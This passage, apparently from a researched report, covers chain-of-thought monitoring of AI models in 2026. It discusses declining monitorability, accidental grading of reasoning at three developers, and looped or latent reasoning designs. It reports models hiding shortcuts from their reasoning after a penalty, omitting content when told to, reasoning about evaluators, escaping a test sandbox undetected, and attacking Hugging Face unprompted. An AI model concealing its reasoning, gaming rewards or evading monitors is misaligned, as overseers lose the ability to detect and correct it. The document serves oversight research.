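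The scores ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The models usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

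OpenAI concluded that models probably could not yet disguise their reasoning well enough to threaten monitoring. The evidence is indirect, because a model's ability to follow a harmless instruction about style may differ from its ability to conceal a plan. OpenAI said it did not know why models had so little control over their reasoning or whether this would last. It called the test a "canary", meaning an early warning, and promised to report the score in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards.

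In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. Results from the small open model had suggested the reverse for reinforcement learning, so the effect must depend on the kind of training. The paper also found that models solve more problems without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. It called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals, so a company could follow every recommendation about rewards and still lose monitorability.

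### The decline of 2026

A released model, GPT-6 Astra, already showed this shift. Its system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The post complains that OpenAI has no promising alternative ready and predicts that monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is now.

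Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded much of this in September 2026. He called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are much more capable without written reasoning. He also considered Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes this as a seesaw, with models perhaps getting safer while they get harder to monitor. However, developers rely partly on monitoring to find out whether a model is safer.

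The UK's AI Security Institute had expected a decline. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and charities to warn in *Loss of Oversight* that much current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. In a personal note, Taylor described the current state of oversight as "Not great, not terrible".

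In December the institute reported on its own tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor and colleagues wrote that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They found that Astra could solve hard mathematics without written working, and that recent models were better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网, the models still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, and the institute had no figures on how often they do it without instructions.

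The institute also tested a monitor that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. It asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused in 64 percent of runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result does not measure how well anyone can monitor a chain of thought, but it makes preserving that text more important, because actions alone reveal less than they did.

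Models also react to the possibility of being watched. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions.

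The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, which is where Korbak and colleagues had expected it to work. But the institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most explicit statements about training the chain of thought, starting when it launched o1. Anthropic made a narrower statement about a single model.

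| Developer | Date | What it stated | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | It cannot train "any policy compliance" or user preferences onto o1's chain of thought | The model has to be free to express its thoughts if OpenAI is to monitor them |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | It had not applied its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning | The model should be free to think whatever it needs to |
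| OpenAI | March 2026 | It has an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models | Direct pressure could make the reasoning harder to monitor |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | It has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" | Without supervision, the reasoning has no direct incentive to hide misaligned aims |

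The word "directly" in the March 2026 statement excludes the indirect pressures that Korbak and colleagues listed, such as the effect of training the answers. It is unclear whether the commitment covers deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI fine-tunes models on reasoning about its policies. "Strived" is accurate because OpenAI has accidentally broken the rule, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses.

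DeepSeek's account of R1 shows that the practice was not universal in early 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's norm against training reasoning to "look nice" came later, and each company can interpret it for itself. Lawyers have also begun to take an interest. In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capabilities must not reduce scrutiny.

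Pachocki's essay also gives a new account of why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users. He writes that the main reason was to protect the text from pressure to supervise it, and that stopping rivals from copying it was secondary. OpenAI had not ranked its reasons in 2024. His ranking deserves some caution because it came two years later, when he was an executive at a company facing criticism over Astra. But he admits in the same essay that OpenAI's main method of checking its models is weakening, which does not flatter the company. His statement that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring while it was developing reasoning models also agrees with Kokotajlo's memory of discussions there in 2023.

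Safety arguments very probably shaped OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning and its decision to build tests and monitors around the reasoning text. The rule predates both Kokotajlo's published design and the July 2025 paper, so the influence came first through people inside the company. The public campaign mainly helped to spread and defend OpenAI's existing practice. Developers took up the request to leave the reasoning text alone, which required little sacrifice, but none is known to have adopted Kokotajlo's more demanding proposals.

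## When developers trained on the reasoning by accident

A company that has decided not to reward a model's chain of thought can still do so by mistake. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, reads the record of an attempt at a task and gives it a score. For a reasoning model, that record contains the private reasoning as well as the answer, so someone has to withhold the reasoning from the grader. If one team forgets to do this for its training tasks, the scores may start to depend on the reasoning.

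In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported accidents of this kind.

### OpenAI's graders

In March 2026 OpenAI restated its commitment not to put direct pressure on its frontier models' reasoning. On 7 May it disclosed that graders had seen some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning during training. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site, the affected models also included GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI had already released them.

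The company found the problem after it built software to detect this kind of training and ran it on earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the model's attempts.

A grader that can see the reasoning may still ignore it. Suppose it has to judge a program, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing. If the grader considers only the program, the remark makes no difference. If it takes the remark as a sign of poor work and lowers the score, the model learns to keep its doubts to itself. OpenAI looked for such effects in several ways:

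- It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not, and found no effect that was easy to measure.
- It followed its monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one put pressure on more samples than the accident had for any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change.

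OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

### What Redwood's review left open

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its account before publication, and added information when Redwood's reviewer could not evaluate some of the main claims. The reviewer mostly agreed with the final version. In the reviewer's personal judgement, which was not calculated from data, OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1 to 2 percent, the evidence would lower it to 1.2 percent.

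The remaining concern is about things a model rarely says. The reviewer describes a scenario that fits all the public evidence, in which the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks down only those. Because the grader scored 1.5 percent of all attempts, about 15 attempts in a million would be penalized. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it. The rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their justification.

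Comparing graders cannot rule the scenario out. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. The reviewer thinks those two might plausibly disagree 3 percent of the time, which would be enough to hide a 1 percent effect of the reasoning. In a very large training run, even that could matter. The reviewer guesses that the whole run used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 percent of them were in attempts scored by the affected grader, and the reasoning changed 1 percent of those scores, the pressure would have applied to

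10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

The reviewer thinks this plausibly involved more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly such training makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI knows the real amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's experiments on deliberate grading are the best answer to this problem. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change different properties at different speeds, so the reviewer wanted similar experiments on whether a model stops mentioning bad aims.

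The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3 percent chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such statements. Even if it had, a model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging. But OpenAI would have lost evidence of the model's goals before it acted, and later models trained on its outputs could pick up the same misalignment.

All this assumes that OpenAI reported its results fairly. The reviewer wrote that the account would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected the company of selecting evidence to persuade people.

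### Google's shortcut penalty

Google's accident did more visible harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

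To see how these numbers fit together, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts in its first 1,000 attempts, and that the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts:

| Per 1,000 attempts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

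The model would be taking more shortcuts than before and leaving about four times as many unmentioned. But a developer who counted only suspicious terms would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, and one who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would think it had shrunk slightly. The number of suspicious terms fell much further than the number of admissions, perhaps because the model still mentioned most shortcuts but discussed them less.

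Google compared this with a similar run done after it had removed the reasoning from view. In that run, the model kept writing about hacking roughly the same amount, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about it in the first run. The comparison is not evidence that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, since models often find more ways to cheat as training continues. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained worthwhile.

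The result agrees with an experiment Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI in March 2025, in which a model penalised for stating its intent to cheat learned to cheat without stating it. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic has disclosed the most cases. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three that were public by spring 2026.

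The first incident involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. The second was a technical error that exposed the reasoning to training in less than 0.01 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Another technical error did the same in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported this error in April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A reader of Redwood's article quotes a statement that it was confined to tasks using graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

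Anthropic said it was unsure how much the 8 percent had mattered, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic also found evidence that during training the model sometimes reasoned internally about how an evaluator would score its work without writing any of this down. At least one of these cases involved deliberate concealment. The leak may have contributed to this unwritten reasoning, but a model can learn to anticipate its graders even when its reasoning isn't graded.

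Redwood argued that Anthropic could have caught the larger error cheaply, by having someone inspect 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 percent of episodes contained exposed reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones would include at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

The same inspection would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding the error that affected 0.01 percent of samples. For errors that small, Redwood suggested an automatic test that takes a recorded attempt, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the score changes. As an outsider, Redwood estimated that one person could have noticed the larger problem in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks' work. Redwood also speculated that many teams at Anthropic had been building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all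 of them.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered a further exposure, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". A news item on the brokerage site Webull reports that it affected at least 2.7 percent of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls are meant to reduce the rate to below 0.1 percent. That would be a large improvement, but the small error in Opus 4.6 was already below that rate, and Redwood thought it might still have affected behaviour because it came so near the end of training.

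The August report also described a fault in the training data that taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic's difficulty in controlling what goes into training therefore extends beyond the chain of thought.

### Indirect pressure

Training could affect the reasoning even if no grader ever saw it, as Korbak and colleagues had warned, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

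Suppose a coding assistant finishes each job with a short report to the user, and the grader receives only the code and this report. Reports that admit "I did not run the tests" get lower scores, so the model learns to leave such admissions out. The same network writes the reasoning, so the habit of not mentioning skipped tests may spread there. Automatic checks for reasoning exposed to the grader would not detect this, because the grader never received any.

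Redwood's reviewer of the OpenAI accident says researchers have observed this kind of spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that the spillover matters more than the accidents at Anthropic. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of training that in effect discourages it. He thinks Anthropic's models do not distinguish sharply between the thinking space and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders can judge it.

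Greenblatt also expects such pressure to change mainly what a model writes when it doesn't need to write out its reasoning. He doubts that it makes the model much better at solving hard problems without writing out the steps. If he is right, overseers would first lose the model's passing remarks about its aims and its graders, while its reasoning on difficult tasks would remain in the text.

Models can also pick up these habits from one another, because developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on the outputs of an older one. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. If an older model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successor may do the same, even if the developer fixes the original error before training the new model. A reader of Redwood's review added that fine-tuning on written reasoning could teach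 a model that its reasoning should look presentable, even if the examples came from a model that was easy to monitor. The same concern would apply to deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI fine-tunes models on reasoning about its safety rules.

Redwood's reviewer considers it very plausible that inheritance and spillover each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and therefore thinks activists and company staff would be wrong to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. The rule against grading the reasoning is still worth having, because Google's run shows how much damage a direct penalty can do. But a company could follow the rule perfectly and still produce a model that leaves important things out of its reasoning.

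### How far the policy governs practice

The companies' responses suggest that they take the norm seriously. OpenAI searched its old training runs for violations, published what it found, and let outside critics see a draft. It also paid to retrain one model. DeepSeek had deliberately applied a harmlessness reward to R1's reasoning and described this as an ordinary part of its method. The companies that trained on reasoning by accident could also have treated it as unremarkable, but they called it a fault.

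But the accidents also show how little the companies had done to enforce the norm. OpenAI and Anthropic trained several models before noticing their errors. Anthropic had further exposures after it knew they could happen, and Redwood's suggested inspection would have cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its models' reasoning, but OpenAI's disclosure soon showed that it had not. Outside pressure alone is unlikely to enforce the norm if even specialists could not tell that a company was breaking its own rule.

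How much priority each company gives the rule may depend on how much it relies on reading the reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, and for that reason did not take the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Redwood was more concerned that the same carelessness could affect future safety tests, especially once AI systems do most of the development and people check less of it.

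In early 2026, developers seem to have sincerely held the norm against training on reasoning but to have had few safeguards behind it. OpenAI's detector and Anthropic's numerical target are the first signs of developers building the norm into their training systems, but neither can show whether indirect pressure has already changed what models write.

By 2026, safety arguments had enough influence that three leading companies treated training on the reasoning as an error, investigated it and disclosed it. These arguments had much less influence on the everyday engineering that determines what graders receive, at least until the accidents were discovered.

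## Models that reason without text

A developer gives up little by keeping a model's reasoning away from graders, but would give up far more by rejecting a stronger design because nobody could read its reasoning. Latent reasoning is therefore the hardest test of whether safety arguments affect what companies build. Developers face this choice only if a stronger design with unreadable reasoning exists, and it is unclear whether one does at the size of today's leading models.

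There is a good reason to look for a way for models to reason without text. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 sends at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of new information back to its first layer. The vector used to choose that token may contain thousands of numbers, and most of that detail doesn't return to the first layer.

### Coconut: feeding back a vector instead of a word

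At Meta, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, proposed feeding back the whole vector. They named the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". It works like this:

1. The model reads the question and computes a vector at the top of its stack, as usual.
2. An ordinary model would now choose a word and take that word's own vector as its next input. Coconut skips the word and uses the top vector as the next input.
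3. The model repeats this several times. Each vector is one continuous thought.
4. The model goes back to producing words and writes its answer.

Suppose a model has to find a route from town A to town F, and roads lead from A to B and C. A model reasoning in text has to write down one town, say B, and backtrack if it is a dead end. A continuous thought can represent B and C at once, and the next can represent every town one road away from either. This is called breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut had learned to search this way, and that it beat ordinary chain of thought on some logic tasks that need a lot of searching.

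Models that reason in vectors instead of text did less well in mathematics. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a later method, CODI, which trains such a model to give the right answer and to keep its vectors close to those of a teacher model that writes out its steps. Even so, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning in mathematics above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models grew. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so that trend gave companies little reason to try such methods on a leading model.

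### Recurrent depth: repeating layers before each word

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, still produce words, but they run some of their layers several times before each one. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, traces the idea to a 2018 paper. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters:

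1. Two initial layers process the input.
2. A group of four layers processes the result.
3. The same four layers run again. They receive their own previous output together with the output of the initial layers, so the model keeps access to the original input.
4. After the last loop, two final layers produce the next token.

The model stores only eight layers, but with r loops the input passes through 4r + 4 layers, or 36 for 8 loops and 260 for 64. In a problem that requires squaring a number repeatedly, each extra loop could in principle do another squaring that an ordinary model would have to write down.

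Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. The model can also stop early on a token once another loop hardly changes its prediction. On a test of completing everyday texts, extra loops stopped helping after about eight, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) equates the model's computation at up to 50 loops with that of a 50-billion-parameter model, but this comparison doesn't measure how good its answers are. Each loop also takes time, and the standard way of storing earlier results needs more memory with every loop.

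Geiping and colleagues called their model a proof of concept and presented latent reasoning as a complement to existing methods. As Raschka points out, a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping makes this text less necessary but, unlike Coconut, does not replace it.

### The best results of 2026

In June 2026, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* introduced LOTUS, a looped transformer that produced the strongest result for latent reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, it matched written reasoning on GSM8K, a 2021 set of school math word problems. Earlier latent-reasoning models above 1 billion parameters had done worse than written reasoning. LOTUS finished the thinking phase 2.5 times faster than a model that wrote terse equations and 6.9 times faster than one that wrote full sentences. However, GSM8K problems take at most eight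 steps, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of words.

Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. SMELT, a stricter comparison from September 2026, used looped and ordinary models with roughly equal parameter counts, memory needs and computation per token. According to Raschka, its researchers estimated that looping cut the training needed for a given result by about 7 to 18 percent. A company would want a saving of that size, but it would not transform what a model can do.

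Another design from 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, gives each step both the new word and the vector that produced it. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

Latent reasoning may also be less opaque than its critics assume. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the vectors used as continuous thoughts are structured much like written steps, and that researchers can steer the model by changing these vectors. However, methods such as CODI train the vectors to resemble written reasoning. A model that learned to think in vectors only from rewards for right answers might be much harder to decode.

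### Does any leading model reason this way?

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. The report alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety to date (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read.

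Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he did not deny using recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops some layers, but notes that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not establish whether Astra uses recurrence. Its training section says that the company's reasoning models can produce a long chain of thought, but does not mention recurrence.

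Astra probably does somewhat more computation before each word than earlier models, but it still reasons largely in text. Nobody has shown that any leading model in use by December 2026 has replaced its written reasoning with vectors. OpenAI also denies that looping caused the drop in Astra's monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on this denial, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested and OpenAI has not fully explained it.

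Critics worry more about the next model, because a developer can add loops without adding weights. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers, and a new model also has 100 layers but sends each token through the middle 50 twice. Each token then passes through 150 layers, well within Pachocki's factor of two. Ten passes through the same 50 would raise the total to 550. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that twice the depth of GPT-4 did not worry him much, but that the slippery slope towards many loops did.

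### What developers have promised

In its system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in new situations. OpenAI did not define the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes. Pachocki also promised more details of Astra's architecture, but the essay on monitoring that Pachocki published three days after the release gave none.

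Several of OpenAI's own researchers want a firmer commitment. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on preserving monitorability and is now at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trains a large recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era". He added that he would love the laboratories to commit to never training one. His colleague Jasmine Wang also called for a joint commitment. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

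Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called readable reasoning too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop and opposed making it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while it is still useful and nothing can replace it.

A standard would need a measurement, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers one, based on work at Google DeepMind. The measurement estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting any of it into words. Redwood wants companies to publish this kind of information. If they did so for each new model, outsiders could see whether opaque serial depth was increasing.

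### Why leading models still write

In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen argues that readable reasoning arose "almost by accident", as a side effect of an architecture that has to write in order to think longer. There are at least four competing explanations for why it has lasted.

Models are first trained on vast amounts of human writing, which gives them no practice at reasoning in vectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that text may be a "strong local optimum", meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse even if a very different design would be better.

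Models that reason in text are easier to train and debug. When an ordinary model trains on a text of 1,000 tokens, the computer can process all the positions together because every token is already known. Coconut's inputs are vectors that do not exist until the previous step has finished, so 1,000 continuous thoughts would take 1,000 steps in a row. Looping mostly avoids this problem, since all the positions can go through each loop together, which may be why looping seems to have reached a leading model first. Text's advantage shrinks as companies do more reinforcement learning, during which a model has to write one token at a time anyway. But text has another advantage in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method compares varied attempts at the same question, which come from choosing words partly at random. A model that feeds back its own vector would produce the same reasoning each time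 unless developers added randomness.

Developers also need to find out what went wrong when a model misbehaves. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. Companies would want that ability regardless of the work of Ought or Lanham.

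Users like to check a model's reasoning, as DeepSeek found, which gives companies a reason to keep it in text. This cannot be OpenAI's main reason, because it has hidden the raw text from users since o1. Companies that fear copying even have a reason to prefer reasoning in vectors, because rivals would find it harder to train their own models on vectors than on text.

Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. This is the closest any developer has come to saying that it held back a more powerful design to keep text readable. But a company with no interest in safety might have stopped at the same point. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, ran its 22 layers twice and decided that a third pass improved it too little to justify the extra computation. ByteDance chose four passes for a model of similar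 size, so two is not always best, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes were best for Astra.

Each explanation leads to a different expectation:

| Why text has lasted | What would support this | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn from human writing, and text is easier to train | Developers drop text once a latent design matches it at full scale | Latent designs have matched it only in small models |
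| Developers need it to find faults | They keep it until another tool works as well | Investigators relied on it after the Hugging Face attack |
| Users want to read it | Companies that hide the text care less about keeping it | OpenAI hides it and still uses it |
| Safety staff argue for it | A developer rejects a design that did better in its own tests | OpenAI says it limited looping, but not what this cost |

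The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's own measurements of how Astra's performance changes with the number of loops. They would show whether the company gave up further gains available at a reasonable cost when it limited the loops, or whether performance had already levelled off.

### The forecast of 2024

In the discussion of *o1 is a bad idea*, Kokotajlo predicted that safer designs would be less capable, and that models that reason in vectors would be the least safe and most capable. The comment is almost certainly his, since it cites the writer's own documents on the paraphraser and the "Shoggoth" and "Face", which are his proposals.

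Kokotajlo's forecast was partly right, as models trained to write long chains of thought clearly overtook older models that ran inside programs organising their work. Nobody can judge the middle of his capability ranking, because no developer is known to have trained a leading model with a paraphraser or a separate Face. The top of the ranking, which put vectors above text, has not held so far. Text was ahead in mathematics until June 2026, when LOTUS matched its accuracy. LOTUS is also faster, which supports Kokotajlo's view because a company could use the time saved for more reasoning. Another commenter's reply has fitted the past two years better. It said that vector designs had an unsolved training problem, and that companies' enthusiasm might not be enough to solve it.

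He also predicted that companies would move down the list and call each step safe, and OpenAI's apparent small step with Astra and its later assurances fit that pattern. However, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has a leading company adopt neuralese in March 2027, so the date for his prediction has not yet passed.

Models not designed for latent reasoning are also learning to reason without text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, could do tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and that this time was doubling roughly once a year. On that trend it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra in mathematics was already higher, though the institute used different problems and warned that Astra might have seen some of them in training.

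No developer has clearly given up a better design because its reasoning would be unreadable, and technical reasons are enough to explain why leading models still reason in text. Safety advocacy has made latent reasoning controversial enough that OpenAI answered a news report within hours and some of its staff asked for a binding rule. Advocacy may also have limited how far OpenAI went with Astra, but only the company's unpublished tests could show whether it did.
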